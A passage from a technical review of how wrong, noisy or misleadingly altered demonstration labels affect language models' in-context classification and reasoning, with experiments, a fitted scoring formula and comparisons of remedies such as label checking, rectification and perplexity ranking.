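With the noisy pool, four of the six models fell well below their own scores without examples. One of them, Decider Flash, had already done worse with correctly labelled examples. For the other three, retrieval would have looked useful in a test with correct labels but was harmful with the noisy pool. The gain from correct labels was also a poor guide to how well a model did with noisy ones. OpenAI Decisions and Kev-4B gained similar amounts from the clean pool but ended almost 15 points apart with the noisy one.

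Bodner tested a general chat model from OpenAI only on the tool queries. It gained 12.2 points from clean examples and lost 11.7 of them to the noise, so the harm probably isn't limited to models that choose from a list. It also doesn't seem to be limited to benchmarks that the models may have seen in training. On four new datasets that language models generated for the study, the same noise lowered Jev's score by 7.8 points and the six other models' scores by 14.1 on average.

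A single author designed and approved the ten runs behind these results within a few days, and AI agents did the analysis. The design of each run depended on the results of the one before, which makes it easier to confirm a hunch by luck. The direction of the harm is hard to dismiss because it appeared in every model, but the exact break-even point is less certain.

Most of the pools also held equal numbers of examples per class, which real collections seldom do. When the pool of contract clauses kept its natural proportions, the gain with correct labels was 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. When one year's consumer complaints served as the pool for the next year's, the gains were 0.05 and 2.6 points. Bodner didn't add wrong labels to these pools, but a 2-point gain is much smaller than an 8-point one, so wrong labels might erase it at a noise rate well below 30%.

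### Lost evidence, false evidence and mistakes that agree

A wrong label removes a correct example and adds support for another answer. To separate these effects, Bodner took 1,057 texts for which retrieval had found exactly three correctly labelled examples of the right class. One version of the prompt deleted one, two or all three examples. Another kept the example texts but gave each a different wrong label, and a third gave them all the same wrong label, the "rival". Jev's accuracy with the examples unchanged was 95.3%.

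| Correct examples changed | Deleted | Moved to different wrong labels | Moved to one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Two | 89.8 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Three | 75.9 | 48.3 | 28.1 |

Averaged over the rows, deleting the examples lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than giving them different wrong labels. When two or three examples were wrong, giving them all the same wrong label lowered accuracy by another 13.2 points on average. When all three had the same wrong label, accuracy fell by 67.2 points. Of these, 19.4 came from losing the correct examples, 27.6 from the false evidence, and 20.2 from the wrong labels being the same.

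These losses are much larger than those from the noisy pools because Bodner deliberately placed the mistakes in the prompts where they matter most. In a pool with 30% noise, the three examples of the right class are seldom all wrong at once. The experiment is more useful for explaining why confusable noise does more damage. When annotators repeatedly mix up the same two categories, their mistakes are concentrated on one rival category. Wrong labels planted on purpose do similar harm.

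The rival effect also depended on where the examples were in the request. Bodner moved the same examples from the option descriptions into a single block after the instruction. With correct labels, this made no clear difference to Jev (0.5 points, with an interval that included zero). With wrong labels, the extra loss from a shared rival was 13.2 points when the examples were in the descriptions and 6.8 when they were in the block. This difference remained when both versions had descriptions of equal length, and it appeared again on new texts.

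A developer who compared the two layouts only with clean examples would not see that the choice matters. For Jev, the block would be the safer layout if mistakes tend to favour one rival, but this doesn't hold for every model. Among the six others, putting the examples in the descriptions was worse for three and better for two, including Perplexity Decider, where the difference was 15.9 points. Bodner did not test the block with an ordinary noisy pool.

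### A formula with four numbers

Bodner's formula for Jev, whose predictions came up earlier as a test of whether evidence adds up, gives each option c the score

a · log p(c) + β · log(ε + Σ exp(τ · (similarity − 1))).

Here p(c) is the option's probability without examples, and the sum runs over the examples shown under that option. Similarity is 1 for a text identical to the query. The fitted values are a = 0.37, β = 1.92, τ = 13.9 and ε = 0.0225. The selected option is the one with the highest score.

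With these values, an example with a similarity of 0.9 counts a quarter as much as an identical text, and one with a similarity of 0.8 counts about a sixteenth as much. Retrieval therefore gives more weight to every label it brings in, whether or not the label is correct.

Under the formula, one similar but mislabelled example can overturn a nearly certain answer if the right option has no example of its own. Suppose Jev gives the right option odds of 99 to 1 over a rival without any examples. The formula shrinks that lead from 4.6 to 1.7 in log-odds, while a single example with a similarity of 0.9, labelled with the rival, adds 4.8 in the rival's favour.

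Because of the logarithm around the sum, the first example under an option adds the most. At a similarity of 0.9, the first adds 4.8, the second 1.3 and the third 0.8. This matches the deletions in the table above, where Jev lost 1.8 points when the first correct example was deleted, 3.8 with the second and 13.9 with the third. Jev lost 10.1 more points on the third deletion than on the second, and the formula predicted a difference of 11.7.

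The logarithm also makes the formula underestimate the harm done by mistakes that agree, because it gives so little weight to a second and third example. With two mistakes, the formula predicted almost no penalty for a shared rival, but Jev lost 6.2 points. With three, it predicted a penalty of 13.6 points, but Jev lost 20.2. On average, it predicted 6.7 points, about half the measured 13.2. This matters in practice because real annotation errors tend to be systematic and often agree.

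### Checking, dropping and correcting labels

The most direct remedy is to check labels by hand. Bodner checked 10% of the labels in a pool with 30% confusable noise and corrected the wrong ones. Checking a random tenth recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 lost points, about the same share as was checked. Checking the examples that retrieval used most often recovered 1.0, which was not clearly better than a random check. Checking can't lower accuracy on a clean pool as long as the checker is right, so its drawback is the labour. Checking a small share of the labels doesn't seem able to repair most of the harm.

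The experiment with deleted examples suggests removing wrong examples as another remedy, since a missing example lowers accuracy less than a wrong one. But it is hard to know which examples are wrong. Bodner removed every pool item whose label disagreed with the answer Jev gave without examples. In pools with 30% wrong labels, this reduced accuracy slightly, from 80.2% to 80.0% on banking queries and from 74.1% to 73.5% on financial tweets.

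A likely reason is that Jev was right only about 70% of the time on these tasks without help, so the filter threw out many correct labels along with the wrong ones, and those correct labels were the ones Jev could have learned from. Bodner doesn't report the filter's effect on a clean pool, but it would probably lower accuracy there, because it would remove the same informative examples without removing any wrong ones.

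Kang and colleagues measured that loss for several automatic remedies. They assumed that the user has trusted labels for a tenth of the training data, and trained a small classifier on that tenth. One remedy dropped a demonstration if the classifier gave its label a probability below 0.3. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, GPT-Neo scored 70.3% with similar, correctly labelled demonstrations. With the filter, it scored 44.6%, worse than random guessing. Placing doubtful demonstrations earlier in the prompt, where they should have less influence, lowered the score from 70.3% to 52.7%. Kang and colleagues attribute these drops to the imperfect classifier.

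Another of their remedies replaces every label with the classifier's answer, so the noise rate in the original labels hardly matters. But on film reviews with five grades from terrible to great, the classifier agreed with only 49.6% of the published labels. Relabelling a clean pool of such reviews this way would make about half the labels wrong.

Rectification, the method Kang and colleagues recommend, did much better. They trained a version of GPT-2 to read ten demonstrations together and write out ten corrected labels. On the paraphrase task, this raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 52.5% to 67.4% when half the labels were wrong. With clean labels, accuracy stayed about the same (70.3% before, 71.1% after).

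Rectification sometimes lowered scores when the labels were already clean. On hateful tweets, the clean score fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. On the five-grade reviews, with a retriever trained to find helpful examples, GPT-Neo scored 46.9% with untouched clean labels and around 45% with rectified ones at every noise rate. Rectification therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points with a clean pool and raised it by about 13 with half the labels wrong. Without rectification, accuracy fell to 44.1% at 10% noise, so rectification starts to help at a rather low error rate.

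### Replacing suspicious examples without trusted labels

Gao and colleagues' remedy needs no trusted labels, only a pool in which most labels are right. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)).

A question followed by a wrong answer tends to have a higher perplexity than the same question with the right one. But difficult questions have high perplexity too, even with correct answers. Gao and colleagues therefore compare each example only with similar ones, which are probably about equally difficult. Their method, local perplexity ranking, works like this:

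1. Choose demonstrations as usual, for example the ones most similar to the query.
2. For each chosen example, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Compute the perplexity of all five, question and answer together, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Keep the chosen example if it is among the lowest two. Otherwise, replace it with the nearest neighbour that is.

On a set of science questions with 60% unrelated answers, this method raised the score of similar examples from 29.31 to 48.06. Over all six tasks, the average for similar examples rose from 33.8 to 40.1 when 20% of the answers were unrelated, but only from 39.5 to 40.7 when 20% were related mistakes. The method is therefore best at catching the mistakes a person would notice most easily. It helped little when 90% of the answers were unrelated, adding less than a point on the four question-answering tasks, because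 a wrong example's neighbours were then mostly wrong too.

With clean answers, the rule lowered the average score for similar examples over the six tasks by about half a point. The effect varied by task, with scores falling from 35.71 to 33.92 on the Linux commands but rising from 68.62 to 70.06 on the science questions. Some drop is to be expected, because the rule keeps two examples out of every five whether or not any answer is wrong. Even in a perfect pool, it would replace more than half of the chosen examples with slightly less similar ones. Searching a larger part of the pool for the lowest perplexity overall did worse with clean answers (40.7 on average against 43.0) and took about five times as long, though it did better at 60% unrelated noise.

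### A small clean pool or a large noisy one

Anyone with enough trusted labels to train a corrector could instead use those labels as the whole pool and discard the rest. Kang and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison, but Bodner's results suggest it is worth considering. On the assistant requests and contract clauses, a clean pool with only five labels per class scored 3.1 points above using no examples, while a pool with 100 labels per class and 30% confusable mistakes scored about a point below using none.

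So for the assistant requests, 750 checked labels would have helped more than 15,000 unchecked ones. Bodner did not plan this comparison, and it covers one model at a fairly high noise rate. At 10% noise, the answer is less clear. Going from 5 to 100 clean labels per class on the assistant requests raised the gain only from 5.5 to 6.4 points, so even a modest error rate could cancel the benefit of the extra labels.

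## Can instructions or reasoning make up for wrong labels?

Adding a sentence to a prompt or asking a model to reason is easier than correcting a pool of examples, which takes labour or trusted labels. In the log-odds formula, an added sentence mostly changes the prior term, so it should help about equally whether the labels are right or wrong. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most measured a strategy with only sound examples or only faulty ones, and several studied faulty reasoning or distracting text instead of wrong labels.

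### Announcing the flip

Kossen and colleagues, whose models followed flipped labels only partly, tried telling the models about the flip. Before the demonstrations they put one of three sentences, each beginning "In the following":

- "negative means positive and positive means negative" (adapted to each task's labels)
- "flip the meaning for all answers"
- "ignore all prior knowledge"

The sentences helped most on the SST-2 film reviews, with LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B, when answers were scored by the flipped rule. The first two sentences in particular improved performance when the prompt held few examples. The benefit faded as more examples were added, and performance sometimes dipped. In the longest prompts, none of the three sentences gave any advantage, and performance still levelled off below the level reached with ordinary labels. The sentences had little effect on LLaMa-2-70B.

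The sentence itself seems to lose influence as demonstrations are added. If it added a fixed amount to the log-odds, its effect would fade only once a model was nearly certain, but these models were still unsure in the longest prompts. The loss may occur because these models give more weight to text close to the query, and each added demonstration moved the sentence further away. Repeating the sentence just before the query would test this.

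The announcement would be false with correct labels, so there is no gain there to compare. The experiment also applies only to users who have redefined the task. Users whose examples contain mistakes need the opposite instruction, to trust the usual meaning of the labels over the examples, and Kossen and colleagues did not test one. Their models were not trained on human feedback, as commercial assistants are, so the fading may not occur in those assistants. They suspect that a more capable model could reverse all its answers from the announcement alone, but they are unsure whether flipped examples would then help it as much as ordinary ones normally do.

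### What an instruction is worth in demonstrations

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the value of a task description by the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount. Their test case is a simple numerical problem in which each answer is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise, and the predictor has to work out the weights. A description supplies a guess at the weights, and its precision c is high when the guess is close.

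Suppose the description is certainly about the right task, and the predictor knows little else. Before any demonstrations, the description is then worth about

c + d + 1

demonstrations. With d = 5 and c = 100, that makes 106. Now suppose there is a probability p that the description is about the right task, and otherwise it belongs to some other task. However precise it is, its worth without demonstrations cannot exceed about

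p² · d.

For p = 0.9 and d = 5, this gives 4, and the exact value in Nguyen and colleagues' example is 4.7. A one-in-ten chance that the instruction is wrong therefore cuts the instruction's value from 106 demonstrations to fewer than five. Most of that value returns once there are demonstrations to check the instruction against. After 100 demonstrations, the same unreliable instruction is worth another 83.5.

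In this theory, reliable demonstrations serve as a check on a doubtful instruction. If the demonstrations are mislabelled, the same check could make a correct instruction look as if it belonged to a different task.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models, using prompts that stated how precise and how reliable the description was. Without reasoning, every model made far too little use of very precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal predictor. When one description in ten was irrelevant, the three models tested with reasoning also relied less on a description that the examples contradicted. Reasoning therefore helped these models weigh an instruction against examples, but the answers in the examples contained random noise and no systematic errors, so the study does not show whether reasoning would help a model discount bad examples in favour of a good instruction.

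### Politeness, capitals and definitions

General wording had little effect on accuracy, even without wrong labels. Bodner tried five personas and five polite openings on 600 texts from each of four datasets. On average, personas lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.3 points and polite openings lowered it by 0.1. A line in capitals telling the model to think carefully raised it by 0.25. Compared with a neutral opening of the same length, personas and politeness together scored 1.1 points higher, with an interval that just included zero, so a gain of about a point remains possible. None of these requests included examples, so the effect with wrong labels is unknown, but there was hardly any gain for wrong labels to reduce. Wording alone also failed to protect models against text that asserted a wrong answer.

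Definitions helped more where the model lacked the information they supplied. Adding a one-line description to each option raised Jev's accuracy by 10.7 points in a catalogue of software tools and by 25.0 points in a catalogue of invented tools with made-up names. On virtual-assistant requests and contract clauses, where the names were already clear, accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.4 points. These figures also come from requests without examples. Wrong labels did Jev the most harm on texts where its confidence had been low, so a definition that raises its confidence might protect it, but this prediction is untested.

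### Showing a mistake beside its correction

Another idea is to show the model its own mistakes. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) first had a model classify each of eight demonstrations, using the other seven as examples. A second prompt then listed each demonstration with the model's answer and the correct label, followed by the query and the model's first answer to it. The model had to supply the query's correct label.

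They compared this with ordinary demonstrations on 17 datasets, using four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. When the model had classified all eight demonstrations correctly, the two methods did equally well. When two of the eight were corrections, the new method did significantly worse, and its scores kept falling as the share of corrections rose. An early trial with a 70-billion-weight model gave similar results.

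Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think that the corrections confused the models. The models may instead have learned to change every first answer, which is the simplest pattern to learn if all eight demonstrations show a first answer being changed. With two classes, a model that followed this pattern would reverse every first answer, including the right ones, so an accuracy of 80% would become 20%. Average scores are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

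The final labels in this experiment were always correct, so it had no wrong-label condition. But the models did worse when each wrong answer was shown next to the right one than when they saw only the right labels. This suggests caution about leaving a doubtful label in the prompt with a note that it is wrong.

### Worked solutions with faulty steps

In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted extra steps into worked solutions but kept the questions and final answers correct. Some of the steps were true but irrelevant, such as a remark about the five oceans in an addition problem. Others were false, such as "5 + 9 = 14" in base 9, where the digits run only from 0 to 8. The tasks were addition in base 9 and base 11, translating commands into action codes, and working out family relations. They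 mainly tested GPT-3.5, with three demonstrations.

Correct worked solutions raised accuracy on base-9 addition from 7.2% without demonstrations to 46.4%, but solutions with false steps raised it to only 13.1% on average. On family relations, correct solutions raised accuracy from 40.0% to 45.7%, while solutions with false steps lowered it to 32.8%. Solutions with irrelevant steps did better than those with false steps, reaching 32.1% on base-9 addition and 42.7% on family relations.

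Zhou and colleagues then tried several remedies. Self-consistency samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. One form of self-correction asks the model to revise its answer, and the other has it rephrase the prompt first. The table shows how many points each remedy added to the plain prompt's accuracy, with sound steps and with false ones.

| Task | Voting, sound | Voting, false | Revising, sound | Revising, false | Rephrasing, sound | Rephrasing, false |
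|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | +15.1 | +5.4 | −22.1 | +1.7 | −20.2 | +4.5 |
| Base-11 addition | +9.8 | +2.7 | −12.7 | −2.6 | −3.2 | +3.8 |
| Commands, same length | +2.6 | +4.0 | −8.8 | −7.5 | −9.5 | −2.8 |
| Commands, longer | +3.8 | +1.6 | −4.3 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −2.1 |
| Family relations | +6.3 | +9.7 | −23.9 | −8.2 | +2.2 | +14.8 |

Voting helped in every case, but its gain fell by about two thirds on the two arithmetic tasks. Some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, which makes its output fairly random. At temperature 0, the plain prompt scored 61.0% on base-9 addition with sound steps, almost the same as voting's 61.5%.

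Asking the model to revise its answer nearly always lowered accuracy. Rephrasing lowered accuracy on both arithmetic tasks when the demonstrations had sound steps and raised it when the steps were false, as we would expect if rephrasing makes a model rely less on its demonstrations. On family relations, the model scored 47.9% with rephrasing and sound steps and 47.6% with rephrasing and false ones, so the quality of the steps no longer seemed to matter.

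Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing wrong labels when they shuffled the final answers among the three demonstrations. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on base-9 addition and 5.9 on family relations. False reasoning steps did more harm, lowering accuracy by 33.3 and 12.9 points. However, the arithmetic solutions state their result in the last step, so the prompt still contained the correct answer just before the shuffled one.

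The remedy Zhou and colleagues propose needs one worked solution known to be sound. The model rewrites each faulty solution to resemble the sound one, and the method keeps only rewrites whose final answer has not changed. The model then solves the query several times with different rewrites and takes a vote. With this remedy, accuracy on base-9 addition was 60.7% when the demonstrations had sound steps and 53.7% when they had false ones, gains of 14.3 and 40.6 points. The remedy would probably fail with wrong labels. If a demonstration's final answer were wrong, the method would discard every rewrite that reached the true answer and keep those that reached the wrong one.

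### Checking sources against each other

Other tests corrupt documents instead of demonstrations. A model can often ignore a bad document without losing anything, but if it ignores its demonstrations, it loses the correct ones too. A mislabelled review is also hard to check because no other demonstration concerns the same review. Success or failure with bad documents therefore does not establish the same result with bad labels.

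Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, gave 18 models ten retrieved passages with each question and corrupted the last passage. They numbered the passages and used demonstrations that list the relevant passages and then the reliable ones before giving the answer. In one demonstration, two passages contradict a third.

With clean passages, the strategy raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on one set of 100 questions and 1.1 points on another. In each model's worst case out of two kinds of corruption, it raised accuracy by 27.5 and 19.9 points. Anyone who had tested it only with clean passages would have seen little reason to use it.

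Most of the large worst-case gains come from passages with planted instructions, which have little in common with a wrong label. The other kind of corruption, an invented fact that supports a false answer, is more like one. Averaged over the 18 models, the strategy raised accuracy with invented facts by between 7 and 8 points on the first set of questions and about 17 on the second, still far more than with clean passages. But nine of the ten passages were sound, so the models usually had something to check the false one against.

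### Distractors and reasoning models

Newer reasoning models write out a long chain of thought without special prompting. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on 11 datasets, with and without a distractor, which was a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 without a distractor to 48.0 with the passage resembling the question.

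They then tried a prompt that guides a model to find and use the relevant material. Across three smaller models and three kinds of distractor, it changed the average score by less than a point in six of the nine cases. The other three changes were −2.2, −6.3 and +8.1 points.

Even the 8.1-point gain can be nearly all explained by a change in one of the 11 scores. Lee and colleagues average the scores with the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest score. One score rose from 0.8 to 3.5, which would by itself have raised the average from 6.3 to 14.1. Three methods that automatically rewrite or reorganise the prompt's content also brought little improvement, partly because they sometimes removed information the model needed. Lee and colleagues measured these remedies only with distractors, so their gains on clean tasks are unknown.

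Giving the reasoning models tools such as a search function and a calculator improved their results on clean tasks but worsened them with every kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on the tools' output and carried early errors into later steps. They also found that the models produced longer reasoning and less accurate answers when a distractor resembled the question more closely. This does not show that the longer reasoning caused the errors, since a more confusing passage could cause both.

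Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, report that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related. They tested models that act through tools, such as customer-service agents, and made the tools' output or the user's requests unreliable. In most settings, reasoning models lost a larger share of their noise-free score than other models did. Their reasoning was often based on the noise, as if it were a meaningful clue.

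Reasoning can still help despite a larger relative loss. Across the seven models with results both with and without reasoning, it raised success rates on the customer-service tasks by an average of 6.9 percentage points with normal tools and 7.3 with faulty ones. The gains were 4.4 and 3.7 points on a second set of interactive tasks, and 3.0 and 1.6 on search questions. One model, Qwen3-Max, accounts for much of these averages, and several of the other differences are within the variation between runs. Still, the gain from reasoning mostly remained when tools were faulty, even though the models' scores fell a lot.

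None of these 2026 studies gave a reasoning model text demonstrations with flipped or partly wrong labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently help vision-language models learn from correct demonstrations. When labels are wrong, reasoning could help or hurt. It might lead a model to detect that a glowing review is labelled "negative" and discount that example. It might also lead the model to fit a rule to every example, giving a single mistake more influence than it would have if the model answered directly. Researchers could test this by running the operator task, in which one wrong example among eight misled smaller models, with reasoning switched on and off and with both clean and corrupted examples.

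## Can correctly labelled examples also hurt?

Correctly labelled demonstrations can make a model less accurate than it would be with no demonstrations, although researchers usually treat them as the safe baseline for measuring the harm from wrong labels. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) produced this effect by changing the demonstrations' texts while keeping every label correct.

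They call such a change task-preserving. If g(x) is the right answer to an input x, an altered demonstration has a new input x′ and the label g(x′), so it is still a correct example of the same task. The label may change or stay the same:

- In sentiment classification, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes "I can't say", and the label changes from positive to negative.
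- In a logic puzzle that describes Alice as a famous musician, the altered version adds that Bob is one too and shuffles the statements. The answer stays the same.
- In an arithmetic problem that adds 7 marbles to 4, the altered version also mentions the marbles' weight. The answer is still 11.

### Accuracy with altered examples

For the sentiment test, Qiu and colleagues used sentences from SST-2 to test 15 models, from Llama-2 to Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. They altered 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 32 demonstrations in each prompt, left the queries unaltered, and ran each condition with 100 random seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last column comes from a control that replaced all 32 reviews with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east.

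| Model | No examples | Ordinary | Half altered | All altered | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
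| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations altered, seven of the 15 models scored more than 5 points below their own zero-shot accuracy, and Llama-2-7B scored 39.5 points below. Larger models mostly lost less, though Llama-2-70B lost 12.4 points and Llama-2-13B only 2.7. With a quarter of the demonstrations altered, no model lost more than 1.5 points. The test set was small (all the zero-shot scores are consistent with 110 sentences), so these results describe a narrow range of phrasing.

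The losses were smaller on logic puzzles. On the hardest puzzles in the ProverQA collection, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% without examples, 57.8% with eight ordinary examples and 51.9% with eight altered ones. Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.3%, 75.0% and 69.7%, so altered examples still gave it about two thirds of the usual gain. On the easiest puzzles, altered examples worked about as well as ordinary ones.

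Qiu and colleagues tested arithmetic only on Llama-2 models, using 16 demonstrations from PROBLEMATHIC, a set of word problems. On the complex problems, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers, while the two larger models' accuracy did not fall. On the simple problems, the largest model's accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

### Correctness and usefulness

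Qiu and colleagues separate an example's correctness from its usefulness. Correctness depends only on the example itself, whose label has to equal g(x). Usefulness is the change in error when someone removes the example from the prompt:

usefulness of example i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i).

If a model's error rate is 12% with an example and 10% without it, the example's usefulness is −2 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Usefulness depends on the other demonstrations and the kind of query, so the same example can help in one prompt and hurt in another.

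Their experiments replaced many examples at once, so we can compare a whole set with no examples but can't determine the usefulness of any single example. For Llama-2-7B on ordinary sentences, performance was 39.5 points lower with the 32 altered examples than with none.

Qiu and colleagues also altered the test sentences to see how usefulness depends on the query. All the queries in this table are altered, and an answer counts as right if it matches the sentiment of the altered sentence.

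| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary | 32 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

In perhaps the most worrying result in the study (middle column), ordinary, correctly labelled film reviews pushed 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot accuracy on altered sentences. Qwen2.5-32B lost 41.8 points. On ordinary sentences, it scored 100% with no examples, with ordinary examples and with altered examples, so a test on those sentences would have shown no difference between the two sets of examples. On altered sentences, its accuracy differed by 61.9 points between the two sets. A gain measured with one set of correct examples therefore may not hold for another set, or for the same set with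 differently phrased queries.

### Does the model infer a different task?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to a change in what the model infers from the prompt. Demonstrations suggest which task to do, what kind of input to expect, and which features of that input matter. After many sentences like "I can't say...", a model may treat reversing the sentiment as part of the task and reverse the sentiment of ordinary reviews too.

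In the control, where the demonstrations were neutral facts with no sentiment, most models lost little or nothing. The losses with altered reviews are therefore unlikely to arise merely because unusual demonstrations disrupt the prompt or hide what the task is. Llama-2-7B, a partial exception, lost 14.4 points with facts, a third of the 43.1 it lost with altered reviews.

In the test on altered queries, Llama-2-7B classified 93.6% of the altered sentences correctly without examples and 88.7% with altered examples. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models can't understand the altered sentences. The test also directly supports the proposed explanation, that altered examples lead a model to expect altered sentences. If so, altered examples should help with such sentences, and 11 of the 15 models did better on them with altered examples than with ordinary ones.

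However, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B did much worse. Every alteration reverses the sentiment, so a wrong answer to an altered sentence is always the original sentence's label. Qwen3.5-2B gave that label 84% of the time when given 32 correctly labelled examples of reversal, compared with 42% when given none. The more examples it was given of "can't" reversing the sentiment, the more often it seems to have answered as if the word weren't there. If the examples had made it more likely to treat sentences as altered, it would have given the original label less often.

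The theory is also hard to test in its general form. In Qiu and colleagues' account, each demonstration has a weight, and the harm depends on the total weight of the altered ones. They don't measure these weights, so a large weight can explain any large loss. One way to probe the weights was to change the order of the examples. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations altered, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the altered ones came last and 72.9% when their positions were random, which would fit late examples having more weight. But Llama-3.1-8B did better with the altered ones last, at 92.8% against 88.5%.

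### Copying from a similar example

Another explanation fits most of these results about as well. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a copying effect, where a model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query, whether or not that label is right. An altered review closely resembles its original, and on average 87% of the distinct words and punctuation marks in the two versions appear in both. So if the query praises a film and a nearly identical demonstration says "I can't say" and is labelled "negative", copying that label gives the wrong answer even though the demonstration is labelled correctly.

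Copying also explains why facts did little harm, since a sentence about the sun doesn't resemble a film review, and why ordinary examples did so much harm on altered queries. Qiu and colleagues found that when only a small share of the demonstrations was altered, accuracy fell less if the altered sentences looked less like the originals. They take this to mean that altered examples are harder for a model to discount when their form is familiar, but copying would produce the same result. Testing negated sentences on subjects unrelated to the query would help separate the two explanations, because copying should then do little harm, while a general expectation of reversal could still do a lot.

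Copying can explain only some of the results. Kossen and colleagues included the query and its label among the demonstrations, so that a model could look up the answer. On SST-2, accuracy was perfect with four copies but not with one. One similar sentence would presumably have less influence than an exact copy, though a prompt with 32 demonstrations may contain several similar ones. Copying also doesn't explain why the two small models got worse on altered queries, because the most similar demonstrations should then have had the right label.

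Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested copying more directly, using invented words for which no model could have a prior. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and then show that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um". The model must then give the form for many big "wugs". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example would answer "wug-or-um", even though every definition and example in the prompt is correct.

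Six of 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%. When Yang, Guo and colleagues removed the closest example, the copied answer became less likely, while removing unrelated lines had little effect. Model size did not determine whether a model copied. Pythia-12B did, but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions.

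Reasoning models can copy whole steps in the same way. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models high-quality worked solutions to problems similar to each query, retrieved from a collection of 114,000. Giving one solution lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16% compared with no examples, and giving three lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, both the example and the query were about the digits 1 to 8. The model copied a step that split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and so missed the query's requirement of divisibility by 22.

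If copying causes part of the loss, hiding the examples partway through should reduce it. Wang, Liang and colleagues let the model reason with the examples in view, then removed them before it wrote its answer. This recovered some of the loss, but accuracy stayed below the level reached when the model never saw examples, as the reasoning may already have contained copied steps. The models also failed to carry over useful methods from the examples, so copying is only part of the problem.

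### One correct example or another

Even correctly labelled examples can skew a model's answers, depending on which ones are chosen. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, which has three possible answers (entailment, contradiction and neutral), they compared how often a model gave each answer with how often that answer was correct. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B would have had to change 14.1% of its answers to match the true proportions. One correctly labelled entailment example reduced this to 0.7%, while one correctly labelled neutral example raised it to 29.6%. A model can match the true proportions and still get individual answers wrong, but the single entailment example also gave this model its best score on the task, better than any larger set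 of examples.

Phi-4-mini's results were even odder. With a single correct example, it gave nearly all MNLI queries the same answer, and it still did badly with five. With 15, it reached 80.7% accuracy and nearly matched the best model in the study. Missing labels cannot fully explain the poor results, because the prompts with three examples contained one of each class. Whether demonstrations appear to harm or help this model therefore depends on how many are tested.

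### Two collapses that nobody has explained

Perplexity's Decider Flash was the main exception to the retrieval gains that Bodner measured. Without examples, it correctly classified 98.9% of the clauses in a dataset of 25 types of Scottish lease clause, one of four datasets that language models wrote for the study. Its accuracy fell to 28.0% when it was given three correctly labelled examples of the right type, but was 96.9% when the same examples had wrong labels.

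On the lease clauses, correctly labelled examples lowered accuracy by 70.9 points compared with no examples, while wrongly labelled ones lowered it by 2.0. A test with only wrong labels would have made the examples look almost harmless. The same pattern appeared on a public set of contract clauses, where accuracy fell from 93% to between 39% and 45% with correctly labelled examples but stayed between 86% and 94% with mislabelled ones.

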